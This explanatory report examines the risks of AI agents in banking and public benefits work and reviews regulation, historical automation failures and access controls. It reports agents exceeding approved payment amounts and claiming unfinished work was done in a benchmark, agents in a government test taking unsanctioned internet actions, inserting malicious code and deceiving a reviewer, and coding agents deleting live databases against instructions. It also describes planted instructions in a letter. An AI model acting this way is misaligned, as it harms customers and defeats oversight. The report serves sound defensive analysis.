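Rupawalla audited nine *Bank-World* tasks in which the agent needed a colleague's approval for a specific action and amount. Agents took the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval requirement in 41 of them (16%). In 31 of these, they had no prior approval, and in five they exceeded the approved amount. The other five were minor breaches, payments $20.47 below the approved sum. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised request was still pending and then transferred $51,800, although it had approval for only $43,650.

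Gemini broke the approval requirement in 17 of 64 attempts, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67. Grok's result shows that a current model can follow such a requirement consistently, at least in this test. But Grok also had the lowest completion rate on the single-instruction tasks, so a bank choosing by overall score might pass over the model that followed the approval requirement best.

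An agent with access to too many records could breach privacy at a public agency. Suppose a housing office tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent's login also opens tax and health records. If a claimant's file lacks proof of income, the agent may find it in a record that the office has no legal right to consult, which could make the award unlawful even if it is correct.

The most serious recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6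 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer reviewer, who rejected the code. The agent also left instructions intended for other AI systems, so agents can be the source of prompt injection as well as its target. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically told to deceive. AISI found no resulting harm.

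These results don't give a rate that a bank could apply to its own agents. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safety filters and given the agents internet access, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

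OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents. AISI argues that these cases together suggest that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority in internal research, as well as from people misusing public models.

Some clerical tasks are impossible to complete as assigned. For example, some stuck payments have no valid destination, and the only correct response is to return the money. The repair agent's persistence is useful when it searches the builder's messages for a new account, but it becomes dangerous when there is no account to find. The opinion piece *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks* (Galletti, 2026) makes a related argument that an agent can create weaknesses in a bank's systems by taking unexpected actions that serve its assigned goal. A bank would make this worse by rewarding its agent's supplier for every case closed.

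### One error repeated across thousands of cases

An agent uses the same model, instructions and reference documents for every case, so an error that comes from one of these is likely to recur whenever a similar case does. When a clerk misunderstands a rule, by contrast, the mistake affects that clerk's own cases, and a colleague may well read the rule correctly.

Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer helps against random mistakes, but it can make a systematic one look well confirmed. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests this with errors that depend on a document's file format. When a format systematically disrupted the model's reading, three runs tended to produce the same error, and the wrong answer won the vote. Converting documents to a more reliable format first worked better, reducing format-related errors in decisions by 44% on average.

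Guda and colleagues' own vetting system made a systematic error. An outdated policy had remained among the documents the agent consulted, and the agent applied it correctly, so it kept demanding checks from customers who no longer needed them. An internal audit found the problem, which attack-style security testing had missed.

A *Bank-World* task shows how the same kind of error could cost customers money. The agent had to credit a merchant for two returned purchases and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. All four models made this error, and in 23 of the attempts it left the customer $344.20 short. A bank that repeated the error on a thousand similar returns would take about $344,000 it wasn't owed, in amounts small enough for many customers to overlook.

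Older automation has already caused similar failures in government. In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, as Afane and colleagues recount. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. The system did not use a language model. If it had, the error would have been harder to diagnose, because investigators would have had no faulty rule to read.

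Repeated mistakes leave a pattern, so they take far less time to trace than an equal number of unrelated ones. Anybody who had sorted the VA list by value would have seen more than a thousand contracts at exactly $34 million. Once an institution has found such a pattern, it can search for every case that matches.

### Failure that looks like normal operation

People usually notice a failure in a computer system when a program crashes, a payment bounces or two totals disagree. An AI agent's mistake may cause none of these, because the agent can produce a valid record in the correct format with a plausible reason attached.

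In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. The correct shares depended partly on one partner's unpaid debt of $275. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, so they would all have passed a check on the total. But in 15 of them, one partner received $165 too much, and the other two received $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

Laban and colleagues found in their editing test that weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the strongest models' errors were mostly incorrect changes to content that remained. In a ledger, a simple row count can catch a missing row but not an altered amount. Errors may therefore become rarer but harder to find as models improve.

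Agents also sometimes report work that they haven't finished. In a *Bank-World* task about the sale of a truck, one agent told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the vehicle, when the agent had only asked another department to do so. Across all the single-instruction tasks, agents made an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them, or 30%. At a benefits agency, the same failure could leave a claim marked as approved and the case closed, with no payment set up. The agency's figures would count the case as a success, hiding the error until the claimant asked about the missing money.

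Even an institution that becomes suspicious may struggle to find out what happened. The vetting system that Guda and colleagues describe logged the agent's tool calls, but staff couldn't tell which customer decisions each call had contributed to.

Silent failures are expensive mainly because they continue unnoticed. If the fictional bank's agent began choosing the wrong account in all 100 of its daily account changes, it would send $2 million a day to the wrong places and report each repair as complete. The first warning might come two weeks later, from a supplier chasing a late payment. By then, the agent would have misdirected $20 million over ten working days.

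### When many institutions use the same model

An institution can record its own agent's errors, but it can't see whether its competitors' agents are making the same ones. Suppose ten banks run identical repair agents, and each has one disastrous day in 84 when all 2,000 of its repairs fail. If the causes are unrelated, three or more banks would have a disastrous day together only about once in 14 years. If the cause is shared, such as a faulty update from the supplier, all ten fail together every 84 days, with 20,000 failed repairs totaling $400 million in a single day. Each bank averages about 24 failures a day in both cases, so no bank could tell from its own average which case it was in.

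A shared update is only one possible cause. Agents that use the same model may misread the same new document format, and text that misleads one bank's agent may mislead the others. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that finance is particularly vulnerable to attack because it depends heavily on a limited set of outside models. In trading, similar agents could react to the same news by selling the same assets. According to Gong, the Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements have raised concerns about dependence on the same suppliers and correlated behaviour by models.

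Public agencies could fail together in a way that is harder to notice. The systems in the Colorado study differed in how often they wrongly refused or approved incomplete claims. If several states chose the model that mostly refused, they would probably turn away the same kinds of claimant. An official who compared her state's refusal rate with a neighbour's would find them similar and might be reassured.

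These are arguments about what could happen, not records of institutions' agents failing together. Kurshan and colleagues don't measure joint failure. Gong's model links the concentration and design of agents to market stability, but Gong states that the paper's evidence doesn't validate it. That evidence is about how share prices responded to announcements about AI agents, not about agents' errors.

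In tests, different models have made the same errors, even when they came from different suppliers. All four models tested in *Bank-World* charged the same fees twice, and all four failed the same calculation of available funds in every attempt. The 15 wrong divisions of the partners' cash came from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and contained identical payments. A bank that uses a second company's model to check the first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

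In the same test, Opus and Sol divided the partners' cash correctly in all 16 of their attempts, so checking against either would have exposed the other models' mistake on that task. Some of the shared errors may also come from how Rupawalla wrote or graded the tasks. Banks using the same model would connect it to different records, instructions and approval rules, which should make their errors somewhat less correlated. Gong expects the danger to depend more on these arrangements than on the model's intelligence, which is plausible but untested.

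## Deciding which operations an agent may perform

No institution can rule out all of these failures, so each has to choose which operations it could tolerate an agent getting wrong. To do this, it can list every use of an agent, rate the harm each use could do, set an autonomy level for each operation, and then write down what the agent must refuse or pass to a person. It also has to check that each operation is lawful. The software in the Australian government's Robodebt scheme did what its designers intended, but it applied an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019.

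### Listing and rating each use

An institution needs to know which agents it has before it can rate them. BNY's staff build their own agents, and suppliers can add agents to software that a bank already uses. An article in the National Law Review therefore advises banks to list AI functions inside other companies' products too. The OCC suggests linking each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

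At the fictional bank, the entry for the repair agent would list the head of payment operations as the agent's owner. It would show that the agent can read the repair queue, customers' messages and earlier payments, and that it can edit some fields of a stuck payment and release it. It would also list the team that takes over the 2,000 daily repairs if the bank has to switch the agent off.

The bank then rates the use on four factors. Consequence is the harm a wrong action could do to a customer, the bank or others. Reversibility is how fully anyone could undo that harm. Autonomy is how much the agent would do before a person checked its work. Data sensitivity is the damage the agent could do by misusing or disclosing the records it can open.

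Adding up an operation's ratings would hide which risks are high. Suppose the bank scores each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. Sending money to a new account might score 5 for reversibility and 1 for data sensitivity, while searching medical files without changing them might score 1 for reversibility and 5 for data sensitivity. Both total 6, but the payment needs a limit on what the agent can send, and the search needs a limit on what it can open. A very high rating on any one factor should be enough to require a safeguard against that harm.

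Autonomy is the easiest of the four for an institution to change. A benefits office, for example, can limit its agent to recommendations, but it can't make an eviction less serious. An institution should therefore rate the use at the autonomy level it plans to allow and, if the rating is unacceptable, lower the level and rate the use again.

The repair agent needs separate levels for minor corrections, which the bank might allow without approval, and changes of account, which a clerk should approve. Ordinary code can tell the two apart by comparing the account number before and after the repair. The bank shouldn't leave that judgement to the model, which could describe a change of account as a minor correction.

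The last step is to write limits that somebody can test. "Repairs payments safely and efficiently" is useless for this purpose, since no single case could show that the agent had broken it. The bank could write instead:

- The agent may correct an address or bank identifier and release the payment if the amount and receiving account stay the same.
- If the receiving account would change, the agent prepares the correction and passes the case to a clerk.
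- The agent refuses to create a payment or change an amount, whoever asks.
- If the agent finds no valid account, it stops searching and passes the case to a clerk, who returns the money.

Mayer Brown gives a similar example for customer service, in which an agent may answer account enquiries and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim.

Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Even if an agent corrects an obviously wrong amount and pleases the customer, the bank has learned that its agent can change amounts, and the next change may be wrong.

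A rating also goes out of date. Steptoe notes that new authority or access can alter an agent's risk even if the model stays the same. Han would require the institution to reauthorise the agent after any material change to the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence it keeps. A yearly review could miss such changes for months.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC (2026) issued its framework on 4 November. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following the US government's new practice, but the term covers the ordinary chatbots and agents that banks already use. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

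Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The framework groups 16 components, or areas for examiners to consider, under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
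| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls (approval in the loop, monitoring on the loop); cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; legal compliance; management of model risk |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Human controls, as above; governance and accountability; monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
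| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, which is why the table has 18 entries for 16 components.

Banks already have departments for most of these subjects. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the framework extends the subjects to fit agents. Data governance may cover the text an agent produces and the logs it leaves, as well as the records it reads. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Security staff may treat an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit.

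The OCC also offers four illustrative tiers of risk, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
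| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, with a human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
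| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; fully under human control; no exposure to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; answers to employees' questions |

An agent's tier depends little on its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may rank above an advanced model that only drafts, because a bad payment does harm at once and a bad draft does harm only when somebody relies on it. Coding assistants appear in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 for the same reason. Crowell & Moring advises banks to classify a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, whatever its label.

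This reasoning assumes that agents stay within their permissions. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, capable agents used their internet access in ways nobody had approved. A sophisticated drafting model with open internet access might therefore be riskier than its assigned task suggests, so a bank should assess the risk of everything the agent can access as well as the task itself.

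The tiers also do not clearly cover one common arrangement, in which an agent sends an irreversible payment after a clerk approves it. Tier 3 covers advice that a person must approve, and Tier 2 covers actions the agent takes directly while a person watches. Tier 1 includes partly autonomous systems, so the cautious reading is to put the agent there and count the approval as one of its controls.

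The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework has no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. It is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, which leaves out many US banks.

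An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice telling the bank to fix it. Crowell & Moring explains that departing from the framework isn't sufficient grounds for one. Under a standard that took effect two days before the framework appeared, the OCC needs an actual breach of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. The main US guidance on model risk does not cover agents. A bank could therefore give an agent far more authority than the framework's examples suggest without breaking any rule written for agents.

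Older laws on moving money, deciding credit and communicating with customers bind a bank whether a person or an agent does the work. The framework is still useful as a list of questions that an examiner may ask, and a bank or agency elsewhere can borrow its tiers, but it can't treat a low tier as a regulator's approval.

### Four uses side by side

The ratings below combine the OCC's examples with the four autonomy levels. The suggested levels are starting points for an institution that doesn't yet have a record of its agent's errors. The OCC doesn't supervise benefits offices, so the tier in the last column is an analogy.

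| | Drafting a credit memo | Repairing a payment | Releasing a fraud hold | Stopping a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A loan officer relies on a wrong figure | Money goes to the wrong account | A thief receives the money | A household can't pay its rent |
| Reversibility | High until someone acts on the memo | High for a postcode; low after payment to a new account | Low | The office can repay the money but can't undo an eviction |
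| Data | Borrower's accounts | Payment records and customer messages | Spending patterns and suspicions of fraud | Income, household and perhaps health |
| OCC tier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, by analogy |
| Starting autonomy level | Assist | Act without approval for minor corrections; act with approval for account changes | Act with approval | Recommend |
| Must refuse or pass on | Figures it can't trace to a document | Any change of account or amount | Any case where the customer may be acting under a fraudster's direction | Any case with missing or conflicting evidence |

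The memo has the lowest rating only because a loan officer will read it alongside the accounts. If the bank later feeds the memo into a system that approves loans automatically, the rating should rise even though the drafting agent is the same, because a wrong figure could decide the loan before anybody sees it. Morrison Foerster lists such interdependencies among the factors a bank may consider.

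Releasing a fraud hold is riskier than the payment repair, although both send money that the bank has stopped. The bank stopped the held payment because it suspected a thief, and a thief has every reason to send the agent a convincing explanation. Keeping the hold is easier to reverse than releasing it, though it can still ruin a house purchase or leave workers without wages. An agent could safely gather evidence on both payment repairs and fraud holds. If the results are good, the bank might later let it release small held payments to accounts that the customer has often paid.

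An agent should have less autonomy to stop a benefit than to take either of the other two actions, even though the sum may be much smaller than $20,000, because the claimant has the least money to live on while the office corrects its mistake. Limiting the agent to continuing or increasing awards would shift the cost of its errors to the government, but claimants would still end up in debt if the office later reclaimed the overpayments.

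### What the law requires of automated decisions

Legal limits on an operation apply regardless of how an institution rates it. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

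Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that only recommends stopping a benefit might legally be making the decision if caseworkers almost always follow its recommendation.

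The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions solely by automated means, which the Act defines as having no meaningful human involvement, on most legal grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender therefore has more freedom to let an agent refuse a loan than a benefits office has to let one decide a disability claim.

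The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, which can include decisions about benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't directly govern the state offices that decide unemployment claims.

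The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses of AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI is high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is also high-risk, but this rule doesn't cover AI used to detect financial fraud. A system that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless it profiles individuals.

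These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force, so benefits offices in the EU still face limits during the extra 16 months.

None of the AI Act's high-risk categories covers payment repair, but the OCC places autonomous payment agents in its highest tier. The Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, while the OCC also considers the bank's losses. An institution that rated only the uses listed in the law would therefore miss some of its most expensive risks.

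### How Robodebt applied an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with what their employers had reported to the tax office. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described how the government turned a legitimate check for overpayments into a way of creating false debts.

The law based a person's benefit on their income each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for much longer periods. The system spread each total evenly across the fortnights it covered. If the person didn't provide payslips or other evidence to correct this, the department treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment. Staff had previously done more to get evidence from employers, but now recipients had to find it themselves, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier.

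A simplified example, with invented benefit rules, shows the error. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims $600 in each. She then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her annual income is $26,000, so the system assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight:

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $400, from $600 to $200. The system concludes that she received $400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and sends her a bill:

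$400 × 13 = $5,200

She owes nothing. The division, the tax figure and the benefit formula are all correct, but it is a mistake to treat an average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. From 2020 it refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme, which was meant to save money, cost about A$565 million more than it saved, according to the Commission's figures.

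Repayment couldn't undo all the harm. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal to ministers nevertheless said that no new legislation was needed. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the government neither appealed nor changed the method. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

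The scheme did not use a language model, and a more capable system would not necessarily have helped. The software would have done very well on a test of whether it followed its instructions, but those instructions were unlawful. An AI agent with access to the legislation might have flagged the conflict, but the department's own lawyers had already done so. The scheme lacked someone with the power to stop it until its legal basis was settled.

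An institution can build this check into its inventory. For each action that takes something from a person, a lawyer should record which law permits it, which facts that law requires, and what evidence establishes them. For Robodebt, the required fact was income in a particular fortnight, which an annual total could not establish. The check is also useful for the repair agent. The builder told the bank to pay one account, and an invoice attached to a message may not authorise the bank to pay another. The agent could identify the supplier's new account correctly and still make a payment the builder had not authorised.

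### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefits over errors as small as a missing document or an unpaid share of the fees. It often reclaimed the full amount for the year, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The affair affected tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary committee reported on it in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

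An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate by giving each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of why the system had selected them. The civil servant could check an application for errors but could not check whether the selection was fair.

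A legal review might not have stopped the harsh repayments, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. Rating the consequences could have helped, because a demand that a family repay its entire annual benefit over one missing document would rate very badly, even while the courts allowed it. That rating should have been enough to stop the authority from applying the rule routinely.

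### Whether human caseworkers do better

Defenders of automation can reply, with good evidence, that people also misread files, and that an institution shouldn't hold an agent to a standard its staff don't meet. In 2021 the UK's National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, with some errors dating back to 1985. The auditors attributed the errors to complicated rules, old computer systems and a heavy reliance on manual work. An agent that compared every pension with the rules might have found many of these people decades earlier.

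The alternative to an agent is a fallible person, so an institution should measure both on the same cases. It should compare how many failures a single misunderstanding can cause, as well as average error rates. Suppose that 20 clerks at a fictional bank each repair 100 payments a day and get 2% wrong, which makes 40 failures. On an ordinary day the agent gets 24 wrong, 16 fewer than the clerks. But a clerk who misunderstands a new return code can get at most 100 repairs wrong that day, while an agent that misunderstands it could get all 2,000 wrong. If all 2,000 failed, the 1,960 failures beyond the clerks' usual 40 would cancel the agent's advantage over about 122 ordinary days.

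Robodebt shows the same effect in government. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, so the unlawful method partly predated automation. But they had done about 20,000 of these reviews a year, while the automated scheme started as many as 20,000 a week. A mistaken practice that had harmed relatively few people became a national scandal because automation made it so easy to repeat.

Caseworkers can also object to a rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly, but they did not act. Human judgement is a weak safeguard if managers can ignore it. An agent could provide some of the same protection if it were instructed to stop when the evidence didn't establish what the law required, as the staged process in the Colorado study did. Somebody at the agency would still need to read its objections and have the authority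 to act on them.

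## Giving an agent an identity, limited access and spending limits

An agent can ignore a written limit, as some did in the *Bank-World* tests, so the institution's own systems have to block whatever the limit forbids. The fictional bank can tell its repair agent never to change an amount, but it is safer for the payment system to reject any changed amount submitted from the agent's own login.

### A separate identity for each agent

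A program enters a system by presenting a credential, such as a password or a digital key. Many people lend agents their own credentials, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The system then records the agent's actions as the person's. If a clerk lends her login to the repair agent and $20,000 goes missing, the bank can't tell from its records which of them sent the money. It also can't block the agent's access without blocking the clerk's.

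In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that CISA announced on 1 May, six national cyber agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity. Each agent gets its own cryptographic keys, and a register lists every agent and its role. Systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. This helps enforce the bank's inventory of agents, because an agent that an employee built but nobody registered can't open any records.

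Existing software for managing access makes it hard to limit an agent's access. When Guda and colleagues deployed agents to vet credit customers, that software had no process for fitting a credential to one agent's function, so the agents used general accounts on the live system, with far more access than any of their tasks needed. Access reviews later found permissions that no job could justify. Such permissions count against the lender in an audit even if nobody has attacked the system.

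### Short-lived credentials and permissions for one task

Many digital keys work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and a key that lasts a year gives a thief up to a year to use it. The repair agent makes 24,000 tool calls a day, so a permanent key would have many chances to leak. Anyone who copied it could release any payment in the queue.

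The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done and cover only the records, operations and time that the job needs. At the fictional bank, a separate access service could issue a token (a temporary digital pass) for each stuck payment. The token might last five minutes and allow only the following:

| Part of the repair | What the token allows | What it leaves out |
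|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | This payment's record | Other payments in the queue |
| Finding the missing detail | This payer's earlier payments and recent messages | Other customers' messages; payroll files |
| Correcting the record | The address and bank identifier | The amount and the receiving account |
| Releasing the money | This payment, once, to the account already on it | Any other payment |

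A thief who stole this token could do little more with the money than send a payment the customer already wanted to send, but he could still read the payer's messages for five minutes.

If the receiving account has to change, the clerk's approval can generate a second token that specifies the new account and the exact amount. A payment system that accepted only such tokens would have stopped the *Bank-World* agent from transferring more than its colleague had approved.

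The system also has to check the token at every request. The guidance describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only when the agent starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to reach account functions that should have required a new check. Withdrawing a permission also has no immediate effect if the system checks permissions only at the start.

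Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program, because nobody knows in advance which steps the agent will take. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions on which NIST wants advice. Granting access in stages partly solves the problem. The repair agent could start with access to the payment record alone. If the return code means "account closed", ordinary code would then let the agent search the payer's messages, while a missing postcode would give it only an address lookup. The model can request more access, but a rule outside the model determines whether the request is granted.

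Somebody must write the rules for staged access, and the agent will sometimes lack permissions it needs. Staff will then be tempted to grant everything at once. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation does this "to reduce friction" for an agent that handles purchasing. It would be better for the bank to record each refused request and have the agent's owner decide whether to change the rule.

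### Read access, write access and the US Treasury's mistake

Permission to read a record should be separate from permission to change it. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, treats this distinction as one of the main factors that determine what an agent can do. The repair agent needs to read dozens of fields but write to only a few. It shouldn't be able to write to its own log, because the log is the evidence of what it did.

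A read-only limit fails if someone sets the permission wrongly, as happened at the US Treasury in early 2025. Marko Elez, a software engineer working with the Department of Government Efficiency, was supposed to have read-only access to systems at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most of the federal government's payments. On 4 February, the Treasury assured Congress that he did. Two days later, staff found that they had mistakenly given him permission to change the database of the Secure Payment System, through which agencies submit payments. The bureau's deputy commissioner, Joseph Gioeli, described the error in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit brought by New York and other states.

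Staff corrected the setting and began a forensic investigation. According to Gioeli, its initial results showed that Elez had used the database only in a supervised session, had changed nothing and apparently never knew that he could. A later Treasury filing said that Elez had separately broken policy by emailing an unencrypted spreadsheet containing names and payment details to two officials at another agency, something he could do with read access alone.

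Elez's mistaken access did no known harm. An agent with the same access would be more dangerous than a person because it may well try to change a record whenever a task seems to call for it, with no supervisor present. At the fictional bank, a one-day access error would cover 2,000 repairs. The bank therefore shouldn't rely on the settings page. Every morning, it can use the agent's own credential to attempt a forbidden change on a dummy record, and keep the agent off if the change succeeds.

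### Two deleted databases

An agent under test should have no route to live records. Two software companies learned this after agents deleted their customers' data.

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary English. In July 2025 the agent wiped the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application, after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent could wipe it because its development work and the live application used the same database. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

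Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

A case from April 2026 is better documented because the hosting company, Railway, confirmed the central facts. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, kept its data with Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job on a test system. According to Crane, the agent hit a problem with a credential and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would allow the deletion and found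 one in an unrelated file.

Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the account, including the ability to delete data. One command deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume, which Crane said took nine seconds. His latest separate backup was three months old. Car-rental firms temporarily lost their bookings, and Crane's team started rebuilding them from payment records and emails. Railway later restored the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent had used an older interface without the company's usual delay before deletion, and that Railway had since added the delay there.

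The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. A key that worked only for web addresses would have stopped it, and so would a test system with no connection to the live one. NIST warns more generally that an agent with strictly limited access may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. An institution therefore has to remove old keys across its systems before it gives an agent access to any of them. A test copy of the repair agent should have fictional customers, its own keys and no network path to the payment system.

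No bank or public agency is publicly known to have lost live records to an AI agent in this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because institutions rarely publish internal mishaps and few have yet given agents the power to cause one. Both deletions ended well partly because a hosting company still had a copy of the data, but a bank can't restore money from a copy.

### How an agent misuses someone else's rights

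Even an agent with its own identity often acts on someone's behalf, and it can confuse that person's permissions with its own. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a program for compiling code that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the program to save its output under the billing file's name, and the program overwrote the billing data.

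The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a modern example. An agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files on company computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the employee's do not.

Checking the employee's rights would prevent this, but it would not help when the employee has wide rights and the attacker is someone else. Suppose a benefits caseworker asks an agent to summarise a letter from an employer. The agent works under the caseworker's login, which can open any claimant's file and change the bank account on it. If the letter contains planted instructions to change another claimant's bank account, the caseworker's rights allow the change, and the log shows that she made it.

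The solution is to give the agent only those rights that pass three tests:

agent's rights for this task = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs ∩ what the agent may ever do

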